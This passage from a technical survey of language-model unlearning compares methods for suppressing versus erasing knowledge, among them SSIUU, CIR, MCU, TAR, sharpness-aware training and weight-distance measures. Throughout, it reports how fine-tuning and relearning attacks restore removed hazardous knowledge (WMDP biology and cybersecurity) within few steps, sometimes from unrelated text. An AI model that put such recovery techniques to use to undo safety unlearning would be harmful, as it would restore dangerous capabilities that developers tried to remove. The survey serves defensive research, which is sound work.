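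The penalty also needs a well-trained probe at every step. Suppose a probe has learned that a positive coordinate means "Kuwait City". If training flips the coordinate's sign, the old probe's loss rises sharply, but a new probe could read the answer as easily as before. An objective that updates its probes too slowly would reward this change as if it were forgetting.

Hidden states also omit knowledge that the model stores but doesn't retrieve. The earlier construction adds neurons that compute Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace to a model that never saw the profile. If we connect these neurons to the output but give them a bias so negative that they never fire, they add nothing to the hidden states passed between layers. Every probe on those states gets the same input as it would without the neurons, but resetting the bias would bring the answer back. The four-step argument about output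 probabilities therefore also applies to these hidden states.

### Neurons that block the answer

Instead of asking what a hidden state contains, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, measure what each neuron does to the answer's probability. For neuron $i$ at input token $j$, they define its influence as

$$A_{i,j} = h_{i,j}\,\frac{\partial P_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial h_{i,j}}$$

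where $h_{i,j}$ is the neuron's activation. The derivative gives the effect of a small increase in that activation on the probability of answer $y$. A positive product means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative one means that it inhibits it.

Erasure should reduce positive influence, whereas suppression can leave it in place and add negative influence. To compare the two, Yang and colleagues take each neuron's largest influence over all input tokens and average the change over the $n$ forget questions:

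$$D_i^{+} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y) \in D_f}\Big(\max_j A_{i,j}(\theta) - \max_j A_{i,j}(\theta')\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights before and after unlearning. Replacing both maxima with minima gives $D_i^{-}$, the growth in negative influence. The final scores leave out changes in the wrong direction.

They applied this to the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 after training it to forget facts about celebrities from the FaithUn dataset. For most methods, negative influence grew more than positive influence fell. They call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons". With gradient difference, positive influence fell mainly in the last layers. The added negative influence appeared mostly in the parts of attention that determine which earlier tokens the model uses.

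A separate test supports this account. Yang and colleagues passed intermediate hidden states through the model's output layer and compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a random wrong one. After gradient difference, the correct answer was more probable only about 20 percent of the time in layers 18 to 27, whereas in a model without the knowledge it should be more probable about 50 percent of the time. These layers therefore still distinguish the two answers, since always picking the less probable one would be right about 80 percent of the time.

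Their remedy, SSIUU, adds a penalty on changes in negative influence to the gradient difference loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SSIUU}}(\theta^t) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GD}}(\theta^t) + \lambda\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}^-}\sum_{(x,y) \in D_f}\Big(A_i^{(x,y)}(\theta^{t-1}) - A_i^{(x,y)}(\theta^t)\Big)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{I}^-$ is the set of units with negative influence, and $t$ counts training steps. To save computation, the method calculates influence for each weight instead of each neuron, multiplying the weight by its gradient. In the two-number model, an effective penalty of this kind would hold $s$ at 0. Training could then lower the answer's probability only by reducing $k$, and would end at $(0, 0)$, which is complete erasure.

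To test recovery, Yang and colleagues retrained each unlearned model on 10 or 30 percent of the forget questions and measured its accuracy on the remaining ones. They also tried retraining on 1,000 unrelated instruction-following examples. The table gives the results for Llama 3.2 on FaithUn.

| Method | After relearning 10% (%) | After relearning 30% (%) | After unrelated training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
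| GA | 68.42 | 73.33 | 16.71 |
| Gradient difference | 48.13 | 54.76 | 33.33 |
| RMU | 52.63 | 75.53 | 14.29 |
| NPO | 18.33 | 18.75 | 18.62 |
| SSIUU | 14.81 | 14.29 | 13.33 |

SSIUU greatly improved on gradient difference, the method it builds on, so the penalty had an effect. But NPO came close to SSIUU using only output probabilities. The forget set was 5 percent of 664 questions, or about 33, so the 3.5-point gap between them after 10 percent relearning is roughly one question. SSIUU did retain more of the other celebrity facts, with 84.7 percent accuracy compared with 77.6 for NPO. Its lead was also larger on Qwen 2.5, with 4.76 percent recovery compared with 23.33 for NPO.

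The benefit was smaller on TOFU. After relearning 10 percent of the forgotten answers, SSIUU's overlap with them rose from 17.75 to 31.82, while gradient difference's overlap rose from 19.32 to 45.41. NPO collapsed in this experiment, so it can't be compared. Yang and colleagues didn't run the relearning test on a retrained model, which would have shown how much recovery to expect after erasure.

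Influence is an imperfect measure of stored knowledge because it depends on the answer's current probability. In the two-number model, the influence of the stored strength is $k\,p(1-p)$. It is 0.141 in both the original model and the suppressed model at $(8, 8)$, as it should be. With $k = 8$ and $s = 12$, however, $p$ is so small that the influence falls 98 percent, to 0.003, although $k$ hasn't changed. The suppressor's influence is only −0.004. Measured on the log-odds instead, the two influences would be 8 and −12, and the suppression would be obvious.

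Training can also hide a fact without any inhibiting neurons. In the earlier example with log-odds $ua - 4$, training reduced $u$ to zero but hardly weakened the neuron that recognizes the author. That neuron then has no influence on the answer, positive or negative, so SSIUU would not penalize the outcome, even though a probe could still detect the neuron's activity.

The penalty also compares each step only with the previous one. A change of 1 in negative influence adds 1 to the penalty if it happens in a single step, but 0.01 in total if it happens in 100 equal steps. SSIUU therefore discourages sudden inhibition more strongly than gradual inhibition.

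### Controlling the direction of change

Two further methods restrict which directions in the hidden representation unlearning can change. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that unlearning often damages general representations shared by many facts. Later training on related text can repair these representations and bring the forgotten facts back. In their example, an update to forget "The capital of France is Paris" weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84 percent as much as it weakened the target fact, judging by the similarity of the updates for the two facts.

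For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of two vectors, the activation $a$ that enters the layer and the gradient $g$ at its output:

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g\, a^\top$$

CIR removes the common part of both vectors before making the update. It first subtracts whatever lies along the average vector, then removes the leading principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most across the forget text. Sondej and Yang removed 24 such components from the activations and 36 from the gradients. What remains of each vector should be more specific to the fact.

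CIR works with any forget loss. When Sondej and Yang tried losses on the output logits, the best one stopped the model from recalling the answers, but the model could still recognize them in multiple-choice questions. Losses on internal representations prevented both. Their preferred one, MLP Breaking, acts on the feed-forward parts of the network, where they believe most factual knowledge resides:

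$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MLP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\left[\sum_t \max\left(0, \frac{h_\theta(t) \cdot h_0(t)}{m^2}\right)\right]$$

Here $h_\theta$ and $h_0$ are the current and original outputs of a feed-forward part, and $m$ is the average length of the original outputs. An earlier method, Circuit Breakers, used cosine similarity, which a model can reduce without removing anything. Adding $(-40, 30)$ to an original vector of $(3, 4)$ lowers its cosine similarity with the original from 1 to 0.10, but their dot product stays at 25.

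The dot product closes that loophole, but the model can still lower the loss without erasing the information. If the original vectors for "Kuwait City" and "elsewhere" are $(0, 5)$ and $(0, -5)$, a rotation can turn them into $(5, 0)$ and $(-5, 0)$. Each new vector's dot product with its original is zero, so the loss is at its minimum, yet a probe can still distinguish the two answers.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that unlearning in Llama 3.1 8B mostly altered the few principal components with the largest variance, and that relearning often reversed more than 90 percent of those changes. Unlearning changed the components with little variance less, and relearning reversed less of that change.

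Two theorems offer an explanation. The first states that unlearning changes the hidden representation along each component roughly in proportion to that component's variance, if one measures the change by its average square. According to the second, the share of a change that relearning reverses after $T$ steps is approximately

$$1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of component $k$ and $c$ is a positive constant. If relearning reverses 95 percent of a change in 10 steps, it reverses only about 3 percent of a change along a component with one hundredth of the variance. Reaching 95 percent there would take 1,000 steps.

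Both theorems assume that the network is approximately linear near its starting weights and responds to updates equally in all directions. The proof also treats RMU's target as a small noise term, but the target is a fixed vector of length $c$, for which Yang and colleagues used 20, and the proof doesn't justify treating that as small. The theorems are therefore better read as an explanation of the measured pattern than as a guarantee that changes in low-variance directions will last.

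Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) follows from this analysis. Before calculating the RMU or MLP Breaking loss, it removes the average direction and the leading principal components from the hidden representation:

$$\mathcal{P}_\perp(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\langle h, v_k\rangle\, v_k$$

Here $v_0$ is the average direction and the other $v_k$ are principal components. The loss then depends only on the remaining directions. CIR filters the weight updates, while MCU changes the loss that produces them.

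On the cybersecurity part of WMDP, the original model scored 57.6 percent, and guessing would give 25. After unlearning and relearning, the scores on facts left out of the relearning data were as follows:

| Forget loss | Alone | With MCU | With CIR | With CIR and MCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 54.6 | 53.9 | 50.5 | 43.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 | 52.0 | 37.2 | 31.6 |

MCU has little effect without CIR. It lowered recovery by 0.7 points with RMU and 3.8 with MLP Breaking, compared with 7.2 and 5.6 points when CIR was already in use. This is probably because restricting the loss to some directions doesn't restrict the weight updates to them. The gradient still passes through the rest of the network, where it can change shared representations, and CIR limits those changes.

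Further comparisons support a specific role for the leading components. With CIR and MLP Breaking, removing 32 random directions gave a score of 37.6 after relearning, about the same as removing none, while removing the leading 32 gave 31.6. When Xiao and colleagues compared models with nearly equal accuracy before relearning, the combination still recovered less than CIR alone, rising from 23.9 to 32.6 rather than from 23.6 to 38.9.

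MCU was not always the best addition to CIR. On the cybersecurity questions, CIR with sharpness-aware training scored 28.5, lower than the 31.6 for CIR with MCU. MCU did better on the biology questions and on a set of dated historical events.

Because MCU deliberately leaves the leading components out of its loss, Xiao and colleagues also tested whether someone could restore the hidden representations directly. They trained each unlearned model to match the original model's activations on 80 percent of the forget facts, then tested it on the rest. After GA, accuracy returned to 58.6 percent, slightly above the original model's. After MLP Breaking and CIR, it reached 35.8 percent, and adding MCU lowered that to 28.7 percent. This is good evidence that the combination does more than block outputs, but it doesn't establish erasure, since a probe might still detect information that this kind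 of training failed to restore.

### Audits that could become objectives

Other researchers have measured what remains inside unlearned models without yet training against the measurement. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, ask how much information the original and unlearned models share about whether a text belongs to the forget set. Let $Y$ be 1 if it does and 0 otherwise, and let $B$ and $U$ be the last hidden representations of the original and unlearned models. They estimate the shared information, which they call residual knowledge, as

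$$I_\cap = H(Y) - \min_{f_1, f_2}\tfrac{1}{2}\big[H_{f_1}(Y \mid B) + H_{f_2}(Y \mid U)\big]$$

$H(Y)$ is the initial uncertainty about $Y$, and the other two terms are the prediction losses of probes $f_1$ and $f_2$, which must agree with each other. On TOFU with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, residual knowledge was 0.41 bits for GA, 0.26 for NPO, 0.08 for RMU and 0.002 for the retrained model. Residual knowledge also had a correlation of 0.60 with the success of later fine-tuning attacks, compared with 0.41 for a standard membership test.

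However, the published estimates are too inconsistent to take as exact amounts. By the paper's equations, residual knowledge and "unlearned knowledge", the part found only in the original model, must add up to everything the original model reveals about $Y$. That total can't depend on the unlearning method, yet the published values add up to 0.63 bits for GA, 0.74 for NPO and 0.89 for RMU.

RMU's low score also depends on the choice of probe. Goel and colleagues used linear probes on the last hidden layer to detect membership in the forget set, while Reisizadeh and colleagues used probes at every layer to generate the answers and found that RMU leaked heavily. Goel and colleagues suggest that future methods could minimize residual knowledge during training. Such an objective would resemble PARS with a simpler probe and have the same blind spots.

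Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, try to restore a forgotten class of images by editing hidden representations. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. They select the features most specific to the forgotten class and replace each value in the unlearned model with

$$\hat{h}_j = h_j^{\mathrm{unl}} + 10\,\big(h_j^{\mathrm{orig}} - h_j^{\mathrm{unl}}\big)$$

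The remaining layers then process the edited state. If the network recognizes the class again, Jang and colleagues conclude that unlearning only suppressed it. Most of the 12 methods they tested failed this test on at least one layer.

The retrained model's accuracy on the forgotten class (birds in CIFAR-10) also rose, from zero to between 95.7 and 99.6 percent, depending on the layer. Jang and colleagues attribute this to general visual features, because the retraining started from a network already trained on a large image collection. But the edit also supplies the missing information, in exaggerated form. If a feature is 1 in the original model and 0.2 in the unlearned one, its new value is 8.2. The test therefore shows that later layers can still respond to the class's features, but not that the unlearned model still computes them.

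The test can also miss pure suppression. If unlearning changes only the layers after the edited one, $h_j^{\mathrm{orig}}$ and $h_j^{\mathrm{unl}}$ are equal and the edit has no effect. This may help explain why EU-K, a method that resets and retrains some layers, stayed at 0 percent in every test. A head-distilled network would pass for the same reason, since it keeps its whole encoder. A training objective based on this test could therefore penalize the retrained model while accepting a network that still holds everything in the layers before its last.

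## Adding a signal from simulated relearning or from the weights

A probe can miss a fact that the model stores but doesn't retrieve. Further training can bring such a fact back even if nobody knows where the network stores it. Researchers have therefore used relearning as a test of erasure, and some have built it into the training objective.

### When untaught facts return

Relearning a fact from text that contains it proves little, since a model that never knew the fact could learn it the same way. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by splitting the forget facts into two groups, $T$ and $V$, that share no information. For example, knowing the year of one event doesn't help anyone guess the year of an unrelated one. They unlearn both groups, retrain the model on $T$ alone, and test it on $V$. If retraining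 restores the answers to $V$, they must still have been in the weights, and training on $T$ only undid whatever kept the model from giving them.

The test approximates a strict definition of erasure. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could guess from the rest of the training data, $\theta$ the original weights, and $U$ the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

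For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the model had learned that year instead, the weights after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way. A retrained model also meets this condition, because its training data never revealed the answer.

Deeb and Roger unlearned facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining: dates of 20th-century events, academic subjects, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They used gradient difference, RMU, or training on random wrong answers, and allowed accuracy on retained material to fall by at most 5 percent. After retraining on $T$, every unlearned model's accuracy on $V$ was at least 88 percent of what the original model scored after the same retraining. Retraining often restored the answers even when unlearning had used no retain loss, so the need to preserve other knowledge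 doesn't explain the failure.

That percentage includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60 percent on four-option questions, guessing alone would score 25 percent, which would count as a recovery of 42 percent. A recovery of 88 percent would mean an accuracy of 52.8 percent, about four fifths of the way from guessing to the original score.

The results were different for invented birthdays that the model had learned in a separate round of fine-tuning. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and random wrong answers stayed below 35 percent, where guessing would give at least 25. As a control, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, and it reached at most 31.2 percent accuracy on $V$. They suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. TOFU's facts about invented authors are also learned through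 fine-tuning, so tests on TOFU may make a method look better than it would on facts learned in pretraining.

Relearning remains a standard test in 2026. Xiao and colleagues used the same split for MCU, with 80 percent of the facts in $T$. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) calls relearning an established robustness test for unlearning.

### Relearning in the two-number model

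The version of the two-number model with 100 facts and one shared suppressor shows how the test works. Unlearning ended with every $k$ and the suppressor $s$ at about 7.92. Now suppose someone retrains the model on 10 of the facts until their probability is back to 0.982. All 10 facts push $s$ down, while each raises only its own $k$, so $s$ moves 10 times as fast. If each of the 10 strengths rises by $b$, then

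$$(7.92 + b) - (7.92 - 10b) - 4 = 4, \qquad b = \tfrac{8}{11} \approx 0.73$$

The suppressor falls to about 0.65, and the other 90 facts return to a probability of 0.96 although nobody retrained the model on them. In the erased model, $s$ is already 0 and cannot fall, so retraining can only build up the strengths of the 10 retrained facts from zero.

| Model before relearning | Stored strength of each fact | Probability of the 10 retrained facts | Probability of the other 90 |
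|---|---|---|---|
| One shared suppressor | 7.92 | 0.982 | 0.963 |
| A separate suppressor for each fact | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| Erased | 0 | 0.982 | 0.018 |

The second row shows a blind spot. If every fact has its own suppressor, removing 10 of them leaves the other 90 in place, and the facts appear erased even though each keeps half its strength. Deeb and Roger expect their test to fail in this way if a method hides each fact in a different part of the network.

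To see how serious the problem is, they built a model designed to hide facts selectively. They taught it birthdays by training only the lower half of its layers, then trained only the upper half to unlearn some of them, with the remaining birthdays as the retain set. Accuracy fell to 35 percent on the unlearned birthdays and was 82 percent on the others. Retraining on $T$ quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83 percent, so even this selective suppression must have had enough in common across people for the test to undo it.

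The retraining text may not need to come from the forget set. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2025), Hu, Fu and colleagues report that retraining an unlearned model on general encyclopedia text about Harry Potter led it to reproduce passages from the books word for word, and that retraining on public medical articles revived knowledge about biological weapons. The Harry Potter result is better evidence that the model still stored the knowledge, because general articles are unlikely to contain the passages, whereas medical articles could teach some of the relevant biology.

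### Putting the test into the objective

A training objective can include relearning by simulating some fine-tuning at every step and then scoring the result:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{A}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{after}}(A(\theta))\big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta), \qquad A(\theta) = \theta - \tau\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{relearn}}(\theta)$$

The inner level, $A$, is the simulated relearner, shown here with a single step of size $\tau$. The outer level changes the starting weights so that the relearner does badly. As before, $\mathcal{L}_r$ is the retain loss.

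This objective can separate models that have the same outputs. If the simulation retrains the model on 10 of the 100 facts and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{after}}$ measures the other 90, the model with the shared suppressor scores far worse than the erased one. If $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{after}}$ measures the same 10 facts after enough steps, both models give them a probability of 0.982. An objective for erasure should therefore score facts left out of the simulated retraining.

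Simulated relearning can also detect a neuron that recognizes the author but no longer affects the answer, which the SSIUU penalty misses. In that example the log-odds were $ua - 4$, and unlearning left $u = 0$ and $a \approx 7.94$. One step of size 0.1 toward the answer raises $u$ to 0.78 and the answer's probability from 0.018 to 0.90. With $u = a = 0.1$, the same step leaves the probability at 0.018.

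Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, derive what one simulated step adds. They work with image generators, but the calculation applies to any smooth loss. If the outer loss is the negative of the relearner's loss $\mathcal{L}$, then for small $\tau$

$$-\mathcal{L}\big(\theta - \tau\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\big) \approx -\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \tau\,\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\rVert^2$$

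When $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary prediction loss, the first term is gradient ascent. The second term penalizes weights from which relearning would start quickly. If the simulation sums the loss over 10 facts, the squared gradient is 11 times as large in the model with the shared suppressor as in the erased model, because $s$ can still fall in the suppressed model but not in the erased one.

Gao and colleagues add another term so that relearning the forbidden concept damages related permitted ones. In their example, a model that relearns nudity would also lose its ability to draw skin. This may deter someone from retraining the model, but it doesn't remove the knowledge.

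### A loss that rose too early

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) applied this kind of training to large language models with a method called TAR, which starts from an already unlearned model. At each outer step, TAR runs several simulated fine-tuning attacks on the current weights, measures the loss at the weights they reach, and applies the resulting gradients to the weights from before the attacks. Calculating exactly how each attack depends on its starting point would take a lot of compute, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift of the weights. When the attack is a single small step, this approximation halves the contribution of the gradient penalty above to the update.

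An earlier objective, which Tamirisa and colleagues credit to Henderson and co-authors, negated the simulated attacker's loss. They found that training with it made the loss explode in the first few simulated steps but stay low in later ones, so the attacker was held back only briefly.

The failure probably occurs partly because this loss has no upper limit. Suppose an objective averages the attacker's loss over five simulated steps. Losses of 50, 30, 1, 1 and 1 average 16.6, so they score higher than a steady loss of 12, even though the attacker has succeeded by the third step. TAR instead rewards high entropy, meaning predictions spread evenly over the vocabulary. Entropy cannot exceed $\log n$ for a vocabulary of $n$ tokens, so an extreme value at one step cannot make up for failure at the others. With this loss, training eventually produced a model that resisted the simulated attacker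 at every step.

In their own tests against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, Tamirisa and colleagues found TAR far more resistant than earlier methods, in some cases over hundreds of steps. But resistance to learning is a different goal from erasure. A model retrained without the forget text would start learning that text once trained on it, and TAR's objective would penalize this. A good TAR score therefore shows that the simulated attacks failed, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge.

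### One step in place of many

Running several training steps inside every outer step is expensive. SAM, the sharpness-aware method in the comparison with PARS, needs only a single step. Researchers first developed it to help models generalize. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, apply it to the forget loss:

$$\min_\theta\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \rho}\mathcal{L}_f(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta)\Big], \qquad \delta^* \approx \rho\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}_f(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_f(\theta)\rVert}$$

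Here $\delta$ is the relearner's change to the weights, and $\rho$ limits its length. The formula on the right approximates the most damaging change by one step along the gradient of the forget loss. To first order, this adds $\rho\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_f(\theta)\rVert$ to the loss, so training pushes the weights toward a region where the forget loss is flat.

They made the language model Zephyr-7B forget the biology part of WMDP and then retrained it for one pass on 20, 40 or 60 forget samples. The table gives the percentage of biology questions the model answered correctly, and lower is better.

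| Method | Before relearning | 20 samples | 40 samples | 60 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26 | 43 | 61 | 63 |
| NPO with SAM | 26 | 30 | 50 | 55 |
| NPO with random noise | 26 | 35 | 50 | 59 |

SAM slowed recovery considerably with 20 samples, but with 60 its lead over plain NPO shrank to 8 points. The variant in the last row averages the forget loss over random changes to the weights and doesn't simulate a relearner. It gave much of the same protection, so a good part of SAM's benefit seems to come from flatness in general.

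Stronger blocking can also flatten the loss. In the model with 100 facts, suppose the perturbation has length 1 and we average the NPO loss with $\beta = 1$. The perturbed loss is 0.095 for the model with $k = s = 7.92$ and 0.040 for the erased one, so the objective correctly ranks the erased model higher. But raising the suppressor to 11.92 reduces the perturbed loss to 0.002 and leaves every stored fact unchanged. SAM's inner step uses the forget loss, and NPO's gradient shrinks as the answer becomes less likely, so an objective of this kind ranks a model with a strong enough suppressor above an erased one.

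### Training for slow relearning

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, aim at the speed of relearning itself. They add up how far the loss remains above its minimum while a model relearns the forget set:

$$\mathrm{RCD} = \sum_{t=0}^{K}\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta_t) - \mathcal{L}^*\big]$$

Here $\theta_t$ are the weights after $t$ steps of relearning, $K$ is the number of steps, and $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest loss that relearning can reach. For convex losses and gradient descent with suitable step sizes, they prove that the total is at most

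$$\kappa\,\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta_0) - \mathcal{L}^*\big]$$

The condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest. When $\kappa$ is large, gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the direction of highest curvature, so it moves slowly along the direction of lowest curvature.

Their training method never simulates relearning. It tries to raise both factors in the bound, with gradient ascent for the starting loss and repeated noise for the condition number. Each update is

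$$\theta \leftarrow \alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)N - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_r + c\,\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}$$

where $N$ is fresh random noise, $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction loss on the forget set, $\eta$ is the step size, and $c$ sets the strength of gradient ascent. The shrinking and noise resemble UNDO's, but in small doses at every step.

Neither factor measures what the model still stores. A strong block raises the starting loss, and poor conditioning can slow relearning while the knowledge remains. The sum can also rank models in the wrong order. If one model's loss runs 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 during relearning and another's runs 20, 1, 0, 0, 0, the second recovers sooner but has the larger sum, 21 compared with 10.

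In image classification, the method combined high delay scores with accuracy close to the retrained model's. The results were mixed for Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Tran and Woo added noise and gradient ascent to two existing methods, ESD and SalUn, to stop the model from producing nude images. The share of nude images fell from 0.413 to 0.330 with ESD and from 0.500 to 0.250 with SalUn. But the delay score also fell, from 538 to 517 with ESD and from 530 to 507 with SalUn, meaning the models relearned faster. Tran and Woo attribute this to the Adam optimizer, since they had derived the method for plain gradient descent.

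The person doing the retraining also chooses the learning rate. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B and found that some made WMDP's biology questions take more steps to relearn, but only at smaller learning rates. With a wide enough search over learning rates, none prevented relearning.

### Distance from the original weights

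Another approach measures how far unlearning has moved the weights. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied this in image classifiers small enough to retrain. They made a ResNet-18 forget 500 unusual pictures of airplanes from CIFAR-10. They chose unusual ones because a model retrained without typical airplane pictures would still recognize them, leaving nothing to measure.

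The retrained model classified slightly fewer than half of the 500 pictures correctly, and models from several unlearning methods came close. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on the retained pictures alone. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100 percent for SCRUB, random relabelling and Circuit Breakers. The retrained model's accuracy did not change, so the retained pictures could not have taught the other models the answers. SCRUB had done well on Jeon and colleagues' index when it forgot a whole class, so good results on one kind of forget set may not carry over to another.

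The methods that recovered most had moved the weights least, as measured by the ordinary Euclidean distance $\lVert\theta_u - \theta_0\rVert$ between the unlearned and original weights. A second measure follows a straight line between the two models:

$$\theta_m = (1 - m)\,\theta_0 + m\,\theta_u, \qquad 0 \le m \le 1$$

Accuracy dropped sharply somewhere along the line in weight space between the original and the retrained model. There was no such drop between the original model and the one produced by SCRUB, which suggests that SCRUB had stayed in the same region of weight space as the original.

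Siddiqui and colleagues turned both measures into training methods. One maximizes the distance while keeping the retain loss low:

$$\min_\theta\Big[\mathcal{L}_r(\theta) - \gamma\,\lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert\Big]$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the push. It has no forget loss at all. Another adds random noise to all the weights and then fine-tunes on retained pictures. A third raises the loss halfway between the original and current weights to create a barrier. The first two resisted relearning much better than existing methods, and the third was less effective. The distance term and the barrier term also made already unlearned models more resistant, whereas TAR added nothing in this setting. The most resistant methods had the lowest test accuracy.

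These results make distance a useful warning sign, but a large distance doesn't show what unlearning removed. In the two-number model, the original is at $(8, 0)$. The erased model at $(0, 0)$ and the suppressed one at $(8, 8)$ are both 8 units away from it, and a model with an even stronger suppressor, at $(8, 12)$, is 12 units away. In a real network, shuffling the neurons within a layer and reordering their connections to match could move the weights far from the original ones without changing the function the network computes or removing any knowledge.

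### Which weights move

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) compared distance with recovery in language models. The table shows part of their results for Llama 3.2 1B on TOFU, averaged over forget sets of three sizes. Recall measures how readily the model reproduces the forget answers. Relearning used a mixture of forget and retain data.

| Method | Distance from original | Recall before → after relearning | Usefulness after relearning |
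|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | – | 0.064 → 0.071 | 0.597 |
| Gradient difference | 0.57 | 0.123 → 0.441 | 0.600 |
| NPO | 0.75 | 0.126 → 0.331 | 0.600 |
| RMU | 0.77 | 0.105 → 0.742 | 0.601 |
| Selective pruning | 120.6 | 0.124 → 0.237 | 0.520 |
| Forget-retain pruning | 81.4 | 0.099 → 0.201 | 0.526 |

NPO and RMU moved the weights almost equally far, but relearning raised recall three times as much after RMU as after NPO. The two pruning methods, which set selected weights to zero, moved the weights much farther and resisted relearning better than the other methods. Of the two, the method that moved the weights less also allowed less recall to return.

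Chen and colleagues argue that it matters which weights change. In a linear layer, the gradient of a weight is proportional to the activation of its input. A weight whose input is active only on forget text therefore barely moves when someone fine-tunes the model on retained text, and an edit to that weight survives. They score each weight's importance for the forget set as

$$\mathcal{F}_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r + \epsilon}$$

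where $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ measure the activity of input $j$ on forget and retain text, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Swapping the two activities gives the importance for the retain set, $\mathcal{R}_{ij}$. Their measure, the forget-retain alignment gap, compares both patterns with the squared changes $D$ that unlearning made to the weights:

$$\mathrm{FRAG} = \cos(\mathcal{F}, D) - \cos(\mathcal{R}, D)$$

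Across 30 models that unlearning had not badly damaged, this gap had a rank correlation of −0.78 with recovery, compared with −0.36 for distance. (A correlation of −1 would mean that models with higher scores always recovered less.) When Chen and colleagues left out their own pruning method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. However, all the methods that train the weights without pruning had gaps close to zero, so the measure mainly distinguishes pruning from the other methods. The relearning data also included forget text, and the argument about inactive inputs is weaker for that text.

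Forget-retain pruning applies the measure by deleting large weights that matter more for the forget set. It reduced usefulness and still fell short of the retrained model, whose recall hardly rose after relearning. In a version with no penalty for deleting weights important for retained text, recall rose only from 0.055 to 0.104, but usefulness had already fallen to 0.384 before relearning.

### Resistance under outside testing

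In a 2026 review, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues conclude that a few dozen steps of adversarial fine-tuning consistently undo state-of-the-art unlearning. Developers of resistant methods often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more. When other teams tested such methods, the best resisted only several hundred steps, and methods that resisted repeated fine-tuning tended to make the model lose much of its general knowledge and fluency.

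Casper and colleagues point out that each of these methods trains against a narrow class of attacks, and suggest simulating a wider range. They also see promise in filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data, which produces a model close to the retrained model in the sense used here. Such models have resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning, though that many steps may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

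## Why little remaining information does not guarantee slow recovery

The signals that researchers have added to forget losses serve two aims. Probe penalties such as PARS are meant to reduce how much information about the forget set remains in the model. Simulated relearning, sharpness-aware training and Tran and Woo's method are meant to make the forgotten content slow to recover. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove that achieving the first aim does not guarantee the second, even though one might expect that a model with nothing left to recover would have to learn everything again.

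### Information and recovery time

For a label $Y$ and a model's weights $\Theta$, mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about the label that comes from seeing the weights:

$$I(Y;\Theta) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid \Theta)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and $H(Y \mid \Theta)$ is the uncertainty that remains after inspecting the weights. If the label is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, then $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit if the weights determine the label and 0 if they are no help at all. Replacing $\Theta$ with a hidden representation $Z$ gives the information in that representation.

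Recovery time is the number of training steps that someone needs to bring the loss on a chosen fine-tuning set down to a chosen level $\epsilon$:

$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; A) = \min\{t : \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\}$$

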